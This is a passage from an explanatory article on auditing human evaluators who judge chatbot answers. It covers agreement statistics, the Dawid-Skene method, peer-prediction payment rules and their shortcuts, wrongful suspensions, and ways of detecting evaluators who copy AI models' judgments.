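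In principle, someone should check the second reviewer as well, but each further layer of checking is much smaller. A 5% audit of 1,000 comparisons covers 50, and checking a fifth of those covers ten. The buyer's own staff could read two of the ten in a few minutes. Someone has to make the final judgment, and it should probably be the people who will rely on the results.

Appeals are another check on reviewers, since evaluators have good reason to point out reviewers' mistakes. They reveal only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals an undeserved pass. Few appeals can mean that reviewers are doing well or that people have given up. The former Outlier worker said managers often discouraged appeals because of the labour involved, and told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead.

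A vendor that sells audited judgments can also publish how often its reviewers contradict each other and how many appeals succeed. A buyer should ask for these figures and the total number of appeals. A vendor that reports no reviewer errors has probably not looked for them.

### The cost of wrongful rejection

Audits can harm careful workers. In CWA's survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 31% said a platform or employer had suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. A worker earning the median wage of about $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours a week would lose about $435 a week. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

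One former Outlier worker received a notice that they had been suspended for violating community guidelines, and then a reply from support that looked automated. The suspension lasted three months, until a manager who knew the worker intervened. The worker concluded that software had flagged them and nobody had checked.

A union has an interest in showing poor conditions, and the survey doesn't show how many of the suspensions were mistaken. Other evidence also suggests that unexplained rejection is common. VoxEU describes a survey of workers who do small online jobs on microtask platforms. Nearly nine in ten had lost pay because a client rejected their work. Some had surely made mistakes, but other rejections came from unclear instructions, technical faults or clients who didn't want to pay. Rejections could also lower a worker's rating and make it harder to get the next job. Fairwork (2025),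 which scores online work platforms on their labour conditions, found evidence at only eight platforms of a minimum process for appealing against punishments such as deactivation.

Wrongful rejection also weakens the audit. In the deterrence formula, it raises h, the chance that a careful answer counts as wrong, so careful reading protects an evaluator less. If reviewers rejected careful and careless work equally often, evaluators would have no financial reason to be careful.

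Even a fairly accurate audit will wrongly flag many people if most evaluators are honest. Suppose a buyer has 200 evaluators, of whom 180 are careful and 20 guess on a fifth of the items. An audit with the error rates used earlier flags 16 of the guessers and nine of the careful evaluators, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. If the buyer draws a fresh sample for these 25 and acts only on a second failure, about 13 guessers remain and, on average, fewer than one careful evaluator. The second round increases the number of reviews by only an eighth. It clears people who were unlucky the first time, but someone with unusual tastes may well fail twice, so a person should still read the disputed items before the buyer ends a contract.

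An evaluator facing a penalty should get to see the re-checked items behind it and the reviewer's reasons. Knowing which finished items a reviewer checked last month doesn't help an evaluator predict next month's random sample. A worker on Amazon's MTurk told CWA that platforms reveal little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. Secrecy makes sense for known-answer questions, because the buyer wants to reuse them.

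## Comparing evaluators with one another and with themselves

Known-answer questions and audits need someone who judges better than the evaluator. A buyer without such a person can give the same item to several evaluators, or to one evaluator twice, and compare the answers. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but answers can match for reasons other than good judgment.

### Agreement and kappa

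Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. Two evaluators who answer "good" to everything agree 100% of the time, but the buyer learns nothing from either. Evaluators who don't read the items can even agree more often than careful ones. Suppose 90% of the chatbot answers in a batch are good. Two careful evaluators who are each right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 74.5% of the items. Two who read nothing and say "good" at random nine times out of ten agree on 82%.

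Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let A be the observed agreement, and let E be the agreement two people would reach by chance if each gave the same mix of answers without looking at the items. Then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random evaluators have A = E = 82%, which gives a kappa of 0. The careful evaluators each say "good" 78% of the time, so E is 65.7% and kappa is 0.26. For the two who always say "good", A and E are both 100%, so the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

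The same careful pair would have a kappa of 0.49 if half the answers in the batch were good. A buyer therefore shouldn't compare kappas from batches with very different mixes of good and bad answers, or use one pass mark for all of them.

Kappa also falls quickly when people guess. On evenly split items it equals η₁ × η₂ × (2a − 1)², where η₁ and η₂ are the two evaluators' attention shares and a is the accuracy of a careful answer. If one of the careful evaluators starts reading only half the items, kappa drops from 0.49 to 0.25. If both do, it drops to 0.12. A single low kappa doesn't show which evaluator is guessing, so the buyer needs to compare each person with several colleagues.

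Kappas on real preference data are fairly low. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course compare 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two people judged each pair and could answer "no preference". They gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs, and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.40.

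The same people also rated each answer separately on a five-point scale, at a different time. A person's ratings agreed with their direct choice on only 60% of the pairs, hardly more often than two different people agreed with each other. Ties account for much of the disagreement. A person's ratings and direct choice favored opposite answers on 12% of the pairs, and two people favored opposite answers on 19%.

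Dropping the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.40 to 0.64. Removing disagreements will raise kappa whether or not the remaining labels are any good, so the increase does not by itself support Dsouza and Kovatchev's conclusion that the remaining data are of high quality.

### Estimating error rates and true answers together

With three or more evaluators per item, a buyer can estimate how reliable each of them is. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 does this in a loop:

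1. Guess how likely each item is to be bad, using the share of evaluators who called it bad.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each evaluator says "bad" about bad items and about good ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, five evaluators judge a batch of 200 chatbot answers, half of them bad. Three evaluators read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The other two always say "good". The buyer sees only the votes. The table shows the estimated chance that an answer is bad.

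| Votes for "bad" | Items | Starting guess | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 73 | 0% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 of 5 | 27 | 20% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 27 | 40% | 35% | 53% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 73 | 60% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The starting guesses add up to 60 bad items and 140 good ones. By those guesses, each careful evaluator says "bad" about 88% of the bad items and 33.7% of the good ones. A "bad" vote from one of them therefore multiplies the odds that an item is bad by 0.88/0.337, or 2.61, and a "good" vote multiplies the odds by 0.12/0.663, or 0.181. The two who always say "good" do so equally often for both kinds of item, so their votes multiply the odds by 1 and have no effect. For an item with two "bad" votes, the new odds are

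(60/140) × 2.61 × 2.61 × 0.181 = 0.53

which is a 35% chance of being bad. In later rounds the estimated error rates become more accurate, and this chance climbs to 90%.

A simple majority vote would call all 27 of those items good and get about 27 of the 200 items wrong in total. The loop gets about six wrong and also identifies the two evaluators whose votes are worthless.

Recording separate error rates for each kind of item also helps with honest mistakes. *Spot Check Equivalence* reports these rates for Mechanical Turk workers who sorted comments about the weather into four categories. They were right 87% of the time on one category but only 67% on another. Half of their errors on the harder category went to the same wrong category, a pattern that clearer instructions might fix.

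The method needs at least three evaluators whose answers carry information, for the same reason that the earlier estimate of attentiveness needed three attention checks. It also assumes that evaluators' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. If three of five evaluators judge by length and the other two read the responses, the loop will settle on length as the truth and assign high error rates to the two who read. Evaluators who all copy the same AI model cause the same problem. Adding some known-answer questions and holding their answers fixed during the loop makes this problem less likely.

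Many preference comparisons have no correct answer, so an evaluator who likes short replies when most colleagues like long ones will seem to make many errors.

### Asking the same evaluator twice

Liu and colleagues propose a check that avoids differences in taste by comparing evaluators only with themselves. The buyer picks random items from an evaluator's work and slips each one into the queue a second time. Someone who guesses gives the same answer twice half the time. A careful evaluator may change their mind, and the model writes the chance of this as δ/2. For an evaluator with attention share η, the chance that the two answers match is

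½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If careful people change their answer 10% of the time, δ is 0.2. A fully careful evaluator repeats their earlier answer 90% of the time, one who reads 80% of the items does so 82% of the time, and one who reads half does so 70% of the time. With the error limits used for audits, it takes about 100 repeated items to distinguish the careful evaluator from the one who reads 80%, and about 20 to distinguish the careful evaluator from the one who reads half. If repeats make up 5% of 1,000 comparisons a week, the buyer has 100 repeats after two weeks, at a cost of $50.

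An expert would need to re-check about 3,700 items to make the first of these distinctions on pairs that split opinion 72 to 28. The formula for expert checks is the same as the one for repeats, except that c, the measure of how clear-cut the items are, replaces 1 − δ. Repeats are therefore more informative than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. This can happen on close calls, where c is small but a careful evaluator may still be quite sure what they like. At 72 to 28, repeats are more informative unless careful evaluators change their minds more than 40% of the time.

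The advantage of asking the same evaluator twice depends on why opinion is divided. If 55% of people reliably prefer concise answers and the rest reliably prefer detailed ones, a careful evaluator will nearly always repeat the same choice. But if each person wavers and picks the concise answer 55% of the time, a careful evaluator repeats the choice only 50.5% of the time, and asking twice is as useless as comparing the evaluator with an expert. Liu and colleagues use a single δ for all items and plot results for several assumed values, so their comparison doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. The 12% rate of direct contradictions in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data suggests that people are moderately consistent, even when the format of the question changes.

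This check misses some shortcuts. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. An evaluator who always clicks on the left is too, but if the buyer swaps the two answers the second time, this evaluator will contradict themselves on every item. The buyer should also leave several days and a few hundred other items between the two showings, because someone who remembers an item can repeat the old answer without thinking.

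### What inconsistency can mean

A person who gives different answers to the same question may be careless, or may have no settled preference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. It found 44 cases where someone's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by 15 points or more. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

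The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, with no real opinion behind the scores, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One of the 14 involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person scored it 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like plain errors, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The remaining case seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

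By this count, carelessness explains few of the inconsistencies. However, the researchers put the greetings among the non-attitudes partly because they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about a greeting, and someone clicking at random would have produced the same scores. Whatever its cause, the inconsistency makes the scores useless for training. The buyer can learn more about the evaluator by checking which items they score inconsistently. An evaluator who is inconsistent only on greetings and close calls is probably reading, while one who is just as inconsistent on clear cases probably isn't.

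Ghafouri and colleagues offer a second argument against blaming carelessness, using PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Its makers had excluded people who failed attention checks. When one of the remaining raters saw two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. The argument has some force, but attention checks miss many poor respondents, as the Pew figures showed.

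PluriHarms also reported the earlier finding that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. In a simulation described in an appendix, groups of five raters voted on each prompt. Limiting the groups to the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and limiting them to the less consistent half changed 11. The more consistent raters were also stricter, so a buyer who keeps only them will end up with a stricter chatbot.

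The filter probably did not remove the worst raters. It counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme such as privacy or self-harm, relative to how much their ratings varied overall, not if they gave different answers to a repeated question. But some prompts about privacy are far more harmful than others, so a discerning rater's scores should vary. Someone who gives every privacy prompt the same score without reading further would look very consistent. A buyer who wants to filter people this way should have an expert read a sample of the ratings first.

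### Peer prediction

All the methods so far only detect poor work. Peer prediction goes further and bases pay on the comparison with other evaluators. Its simplest form pays for every match with a randomly chosen colleague, which everyone can collect in full by always saying "good". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this temptation by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach without looking at the items. For each item that two evaluators share, the buyer

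1. gives 1 point if their answers match,
2. picks one other item that only the first evaluator judged and another that only the second judged, and
3. takes away 1 point if the answers to those two different items match.

A pair of evaluators can be scored by how often they match on a shared item minus how often they match on different items. Two evaluators who always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the items are good and both evaluators are right 85% of the time, they match on a shared item with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and on different items half the time, so their average score is 0.745 − 0.5 = 0.245. An evaluator who flips a coin for every item averages 0 with any partner. One who reads half the items and flips a coin for the rest averages 0.12 with a partner who reads them all carefully.

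The score is the numerator of kappa, A − E, so it also falls when the batch is lopsided. If 90% of the items are good, the careful pair averages only 0.09. In the earlier pay example, guessing saves the evaluator about 46 cents' worth of time per comparison. To outweigh that saving, a point would have to be worth at least $1.88 on an evenly split batch and $5.22 on the lopsided one.

An evaluator can lose a point on a single item through bad luck, so it makes sense to total the points and pay weekly. At $1.88 a point and 1,000 items a week, a careful evaluator would earn about $460 and a guesser about nothing, and luck would typically move either total by around $40.

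Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, each evaluator earns the most by doing the same. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays evaluators better. The proofs assume that

- every item is truly good or truly bad, and the batch contains some of each,
- a careful evaluator is right more than half the time, and colleagues' errors are unrelated,
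- an evaluator who makes no effort learns nothing about the item, and
- evaluators don't know whose answers the buyer will compare with theirs, so they can't collude.

Many preference comparisons break the first assumption. The third is also unrealistic, because even a glance reveals something about an answer.

### When everyone takes the same shortcut

Evaluators can score well without reading the answers if they all judge by length. Suppose half the answers in a batch are long, and 60% of the long ones are good, compared with 40% of the short ones. If every evaluator calls the long answers good and the short ones bad, they match every time on shared items and half the time on different items, so each scores 0.5. That is about twice what careful readers score. A lone careful reader in this group matches the others on 57% of the shared items and scores only 0.07.

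Gao and colleagues, who proposed the simple spot-check rule for student essays, prove that no payment rule can fully prevent evaluators from taking shortcuts if it uses only their reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be related. Such a rule pays evaluators according to the pattern of their answers. For any two patterns, the one that pays as much or more could come from looking at length, while the other comes from careful reading, and the answers wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators would then prefer the shortcut because it takes less work and pays at least as well.

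Checking a few items against a trusted reviewer may not make careful reading pay if the other items are still paid by agreement among evaluators. Suppose the reviewer is always right and the buyer scores the checked items by the same rule. On those items, a careful reader averages 0.35 and someone who judges by length averages 0.10, so reading gains 0.25. On the unchecked items, the only careful reader loses 0.43 by disagreeing with everyone else. The buyer would have to check more than 63% of the items before that reader came out ahead, even if reading took no time. If the buyer instead pays a fixed amount for unchecked items, reading doesn't lower pay on them, and checking even 5% of the items can be enough, provided enough money depends on each check.

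*Spot Check Equivalence* disputes how general this result is. In its simulations, 50 evaluators each judged 50 items, and the buyer paid them by their rank in score. Evaluators who made no effort guessed at random instead of sharing a shortcut. At a moderate level of effort, paying for simple agreement worked better than comparing 60% of the items with the truth. At low effort it worked poorly, because each person's score then depended on colleagues who were mostly guessing. These results are encouraging for a buyer whose evaluators guess independently, but the simulated evaluators did not have the option of always saying "good", which real people paid for simple agreement have.

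The paper also accepts that signals that take little effort to observe may remain a strong objection, since people who label chatbot answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. It describes Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy, which is to pay careful evaluators for predicting what less careful ones will say. This relies on careful evaluators also knowing what less careful ones would notice.

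An easier option for a buyer who suspects a particular shortcut is to match the different items on that feature. If the buyer compares answers to two long items, or two short ones, people who judge by length will agree on those too and score 0. In the example, careful readers would still score about 0.24. This removes only the shortcuts the buyer has thought of, and it would not help if everyone submitted the same AI model's verdict.

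### What people do when agreement pays

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find these shortcuts, using almost 2,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk to play a game about Halloween sweets. In each round, every player privately received either M&M's or gummy bears and then reported which one. In one version, three players earned $1.50 for matching a randomly chosen partner's report and $0.10 otherwise, and each player's bonus was their average over 20 rounds. Players would average $0.98 if everyone told the truth and $1.50 if everyone named the same sweet every time.

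By the end, 36% of the groups were reporting gummy bears in every round, whatever they had received, and fewer than 4% had settled on truthful reports. Gummy bears were only slightly more common, at 55% of the sweets. Some players said afterwards that they had reported gummy bears because the other players were more likely to have them. Other versions used more complicated rules for groups of four, which made it hard or unprofitable for everyone to give the same report. Players mostly stopped doing so, but no group settled on honesty. In a separate set of players who were paid a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds were truthful throughout.

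Flat pay had an advantage in this game because reporting a sweet truthfully takes no effort. Reading a long answer does, and flat pay would not make anyone do it. The experiment also tested an older family of rules that lack Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. With that subtraction, always reporting gummy bears would earn nothing. Still, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will settle on the same uninformative report when it pays, even without talking to one another. The participants did see a summary of the others' reports after each round, so a buyer should probably not show evaluators how their colleagues voted.

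Evaluators can also drift towards the same answer without intending to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses evaluators who form a graded impression of an essay but can only report "high" or "low", and who are paid when their reports match. Suppose everyone starts by reporting "high" for the 31% of essays that strike them as at least half a standard deviation above average. An evaluator who places an essay exactly at that threshold should expect a colleague's impression to be closer to the average, and the colleague's report to be "low".

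If two readers' impressions have a correlation of 0.5, each does best by rating essays "high" only if they are at least one standard deviation above average, which 16% are. Once everyone has adopted that cutoff, the best cutoff becomes two standard deviations above average, which only 2% of essays reach. Eventually nearly every essay is rated "low". The paper shows that such drift is typical unless the cutoff starts exactly where a colleague is equally likely to give either rating.

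With numerical scores, the safe answer is usually in the middle. Suppose a buyer penalises evaluators by the squared difference from a colleague's score. If honest scores have variance σ² and two honest evaluators' scores have correlation ρ, their average penalty is 2σ²(1 − ρ). An evaluator who gives every item the mean score has an average penalty of σ² against an honest colleague, which is lower whenever ρ is below 0.5.

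That figure is realistic. The five-point ratings in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had a weighted kappa of 0.48, and weighted kappa is close to the correlation when evaluators use the scale in similar ways. Under a squared penalty, someone who gave every chatbot answer a 3 would have done about as well as an honest rater. Their ratings would never have been more than two points from a colleague's, while about 10% of the honest ratings were three or four points apart. A buyer who investigated only large disagreements would therefore have questioned the honest raters and missed the person who always gave a 3.

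### Honest dissenters

Paying for agreement can discourage people from reporting errors their colleagues overlook. Suppose a specialist finds a subtle error in an answer and expects only 20% of colleagues to notice it. If pay depends only on matching a colleague's judgment, the specialist can expect to match 20% of the time by reporting the error and 80% of the time by calling the answer good.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats this specialist better. The buyer can arrange the comparisons so that each of an evaluator's answers counts once on a shared item and once on a pair of different items. If 20% of colleagues would notice the error, and colleagues say "bad" about 10% of all items, reporting the error earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average, while calling the answer good earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. But if only 5% would notice the error, reporting it earns −0.05 and calling the answer good earns 0.05.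 The rule still discourages reporting the errors that are hardest to find, which may be the ones a buyer most needs to know about.

Some pressure to conform remains even when a buyer uses agreement only to decide whom to investigate, since evaluators may fear losing work if they often disagree. The buyer can reduce this pressure by sending some of the disputed items to an expert and paying a bonus to anyone who disagreed with the majority and was right. Because this check covers only disputed items, the buyer still needs a separate random audit to find errors that everyone made.

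## Detecting judgments that were handed to an AI model

An evaluator who pastes every item into a chatbot and submits its answer can look diligent when compared with other evaluators. The same comparison can make an honest evaluator who disagrees with the others look careless.

Judgments handed to an AI model pass most of the earlier checks. A capable model answers clear questions correctly, so the evaluator passes known-answer tests. It usually gives the same verdict when an item is repeated, and two evaluators who use the same model will agree more often than two careful readers do. Expert audits may not help either. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of preference comparisons, labels from GPT-4, a 2023 model, were more closely related to a person's labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

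### What the buyer loses

Copying harms the buyer even if the copied answers are often right. The buyer could have asked the model directly for far less money, and copying destroys the benefit of asking several people.

Suppose five evaluators judge each item, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right 94% of the time, because the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose some of the five then start copying a model that is right 85% of the time. One copier raises the majority's accuracy slightly, to 95%. With two or more, the majority becomes less accurate even though each copier has become more accurate. Its accuracy falls to 92% with two copiers and to 85% with three, because three copiers always outvote the other two evaluators.

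The loss is greater for preference comparisons, where the buyer wants to know what people like. A model's guess contains no new information about that. A chatbot trained on such guesses may pick up the model's preferences, and nothing in the data would show where they came from.

### How common it is

In an early study from June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries submitted by Mechanical Turk workers were AI-written. The study paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others that ChatGPT produced. It labelled 21 of the 46 as AI-written at its normal threshold and 15 at a strict one. The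 sample was small, and the task was tedious for people but easy for a chatbot.

A month later, the group repeated the task on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates AI use at 28% among people who faced no restrictions and 16% among those who were asked not to use AI and saw the abstract only as an image. The summaries labelled as AI-written kept more of the key terms than the others (40% against 31%), so a buyer who graded summaries one at a time would probably have preferred them, but they were also much more like one another.

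Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have much better evidence, because they matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of the same workers' 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of all submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of those submissions, more than 200 each.

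People handed judgments as well as writing to AI models. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% included something subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the chat showed that the instructions had prohibited AI. They paid for practically the same share of the other submissions.

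The 1% figure may be too low, since most of the donors also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It doesn't apply to every workforce. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms in 2025. They found signs of AI use in under 10% of the responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they couldn't confirm who had used it. None of these figures covers the contractors who train chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, which is a reason to expect a higher rate among these contractors.

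Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. Researchers who had encountered such answers were probably more likely to respond to the survey.

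Of those 44 researchers, 57% excluded the suspect answers and 14% kept at least some of them without special treatment. About 39% rejected submissions, the same share blocked workers, and 30% took no action against anyone. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### The dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI pays contractors, through outside firms, to improve ChatGPT's replies. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several possible replies.

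Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

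Other contractors check whether judgments came from an AI model. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. It adds, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, the training-data company. Mercor told 404 Media that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said that when it confirms an expert has used AI for a task, "we immediately remove them from the project". Mercor didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation, and the article doesn't include figures for how many people were dismissed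 or how many of them were innocent.

The reviewers are also instructed not to tell evaluators why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The reason is sensible, but an innocent person can't answer an accusation without knowing its basis. A buyer can keep its list of signs private and still follow the same steps as after a failed audit, which are to show the person the disputed items and get a second blind review.

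A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. Such sabotage does more damage per judgment than copying a good model but is much easier to detect. Suppose the contractor does each half the time and can recognise the worse answer to a clear question 95% of the time. They would get about 28% of known-answer questions right and pass the earlier ten-question test less than once in 1,000 attempts.

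### Signals and false accusations

Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers, the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 64%. Only five people had used automatic detectors.

A buyer who checks for speed doesn't need to prove AI use, because work done far too fast needs review whatever the cause. But a speed check can cast suspicion on an experienced specialist, and it misses people who ask a chatbot about only a few items. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT.

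Wording is weaker evidence of AI use than many reviewers probably believe. Xu and Malkin cite one study in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI text, and another which found that people have started using words typical of chatbots. A reviewer who relies on style may therefore wrongly accuse someone who writes formal, polished English. Leftover formatting marks from a chatbot are clearer evidence. So are nearly identical comments from several people, unless they were all repeating phrases from the buyer's instructions.

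Pasted text is also ambiguous evidence of AI use. In the 2023 summary task, workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but at the strict threshold the classifier classified 26 of those 41 as human-written. Many workers had copied phrases from the abstract they were summarising.

The warning about AI detectors is now too sweeping, though it was right in 2023, when GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, on 200 human texts from before 2022, and neither flagged any as AI-written, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked leading AI models to identify the author and found false-positive rates near zero on almost 9,700 human documents, though the rate rose on newer texts.

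The rate of false accusations depends on which labels the buyer acts on. GPTZero and Pangram can each label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false accusations when only "AI" verdicts counted, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts counted too. The two detectors also disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), and in 108 of those cases only Pangram called the article AI-written.

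As with audits, many of even a good detector's flags are wrong if most of the work is honest. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. About one flag in 80 is wrong if 30% of comments are AI-written, but about one in three is wrong if 1% are. An honest evaluator who writes 1,000 comments a year would get around five false flags, so no one should ever lose their job over a single flag. Gizmodo has reported on freelance writers who lost work over false flags. Evaluators' comments are often just a sentence or two long, and Xu and Malkin note that short answers are harder to classify than essays.

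A text detector can't tell whether a person or an AI model clicked one of two buttons, so the buyer has to look at the choices themselves. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects AI judgments using the known biases of AI judges, such as a liking for long or confident answers. On preference comparisons, a single judgment revealed little. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of AI judgments it catches with the share of its flags that are right, was 64% for one judgment and 85% for a batch of 16 from the same source. Models that agreed more with people were harder to detect.

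That is still too inaccurate for dismissing people. If only a few evaluators copy, most of the flags would fall on honest ones.

If the buyer runs the items through a popular model and counts how often each evaluator gives the same answer, the best honest evaluators will look suspicious, because a good evaluator will often match a good model. An evaluator and a model that are each right on 95% of clear items, with unrelated errors, will match on more than 90% of them.

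### Scoring what an AI's answer doesn't explain

Zhang and colleagues ask a more useful question. Once the buyer knows what an AI would answer, do this evaluator's answers still reveal anything about what other people will say? Their method adapts peer prediction:

1. The buyer runs the items, or a random part of them, through an AI model.
2. The buyer sorts the items into groups by the model's answer. All the items that it called good go into one group, for example.
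3. The buyer applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule within each group, adding a point for a match on a shared item and subtracting one for a match on two different items from that group.
4. The buyer averages the points within each group and weights the groups by size.

On a scale with more than two steps, two answers count as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance within the group.

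The grouping is the main change from the ordinary rule. To see why it matters, suppose that half the items are good, that careful evaluators and the model are each right 85% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. Copiers submit exactly the answer that the buyer also got from the model. The average scores are:

| Who is compared | Ordinary rule | Items sorted by the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
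| Two careful readers | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| A copier and a careful reader | 0.245 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, an evaluator who copies the model's answers earns as much as a careful reader, and twice as much when paired with another copier. Once items are sorted into groups by the model's answer, a copier gives the same answer to every item in a group, and so matches a colleague as often on different items as on shared ones. Careful readers still get a positive score because they sometimes notice the same things the model missed.

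The example assumes that the model always gives the same answer, but real models vary from one request to the next. If each request returned the model's usual answer only 90% of the time, two copiers would still have something in common that the buyer's own request didn't capture, so they would score 0.115, almost as high as the careful readers.

This is why the method needs assumptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that no kind of misreporting can gain anyone much if the buyer's AI answers account for nearly everything that copied answers share with the truth and with each other. That condition failed in their data. A weaker condition is enough if, on each item, evaluators either report their own judgment or submit something unrelated to it, such as a guess or an AI's answer. The weaker condition is that, after accounting for the buyer's AI answer, two careful people have more in common than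 two copiers do, and more than a copier and a careful person do. The proofs also assume that the items are interchangeable and that a careful answer and an AI's answer are related only through the truth.

The weaker condition nearly always held when the buyer and the copier used the same model. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 combinations of a task and two copiers' models. Two copiers had more in common than two people did in only one combination, where both copiers used GPT-4 on preference comparisons. This exception matters because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and buyers often need preference comparisons to train chatbots.

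They tested the method on two collections of real judgments. Workers on Mechanical Turk had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, and people from Prolific had made 10,461 preference comparisons. Nobody knows who cheated in such data, so the researchers replaced some evaluators with simulated cheaters. Some submitted an AI's labels, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often each method ranked a real evaluator above a simulated cheater on the preference comparisons. Random ranking would give 50%.

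| Model the copiers used | Simple agreement | Peer prediction without sorting | Dawid and Skene's method | Items sorted by the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Mistral | 86% | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemma | 80% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Phi | 85% | 82% | 97% | 93% |

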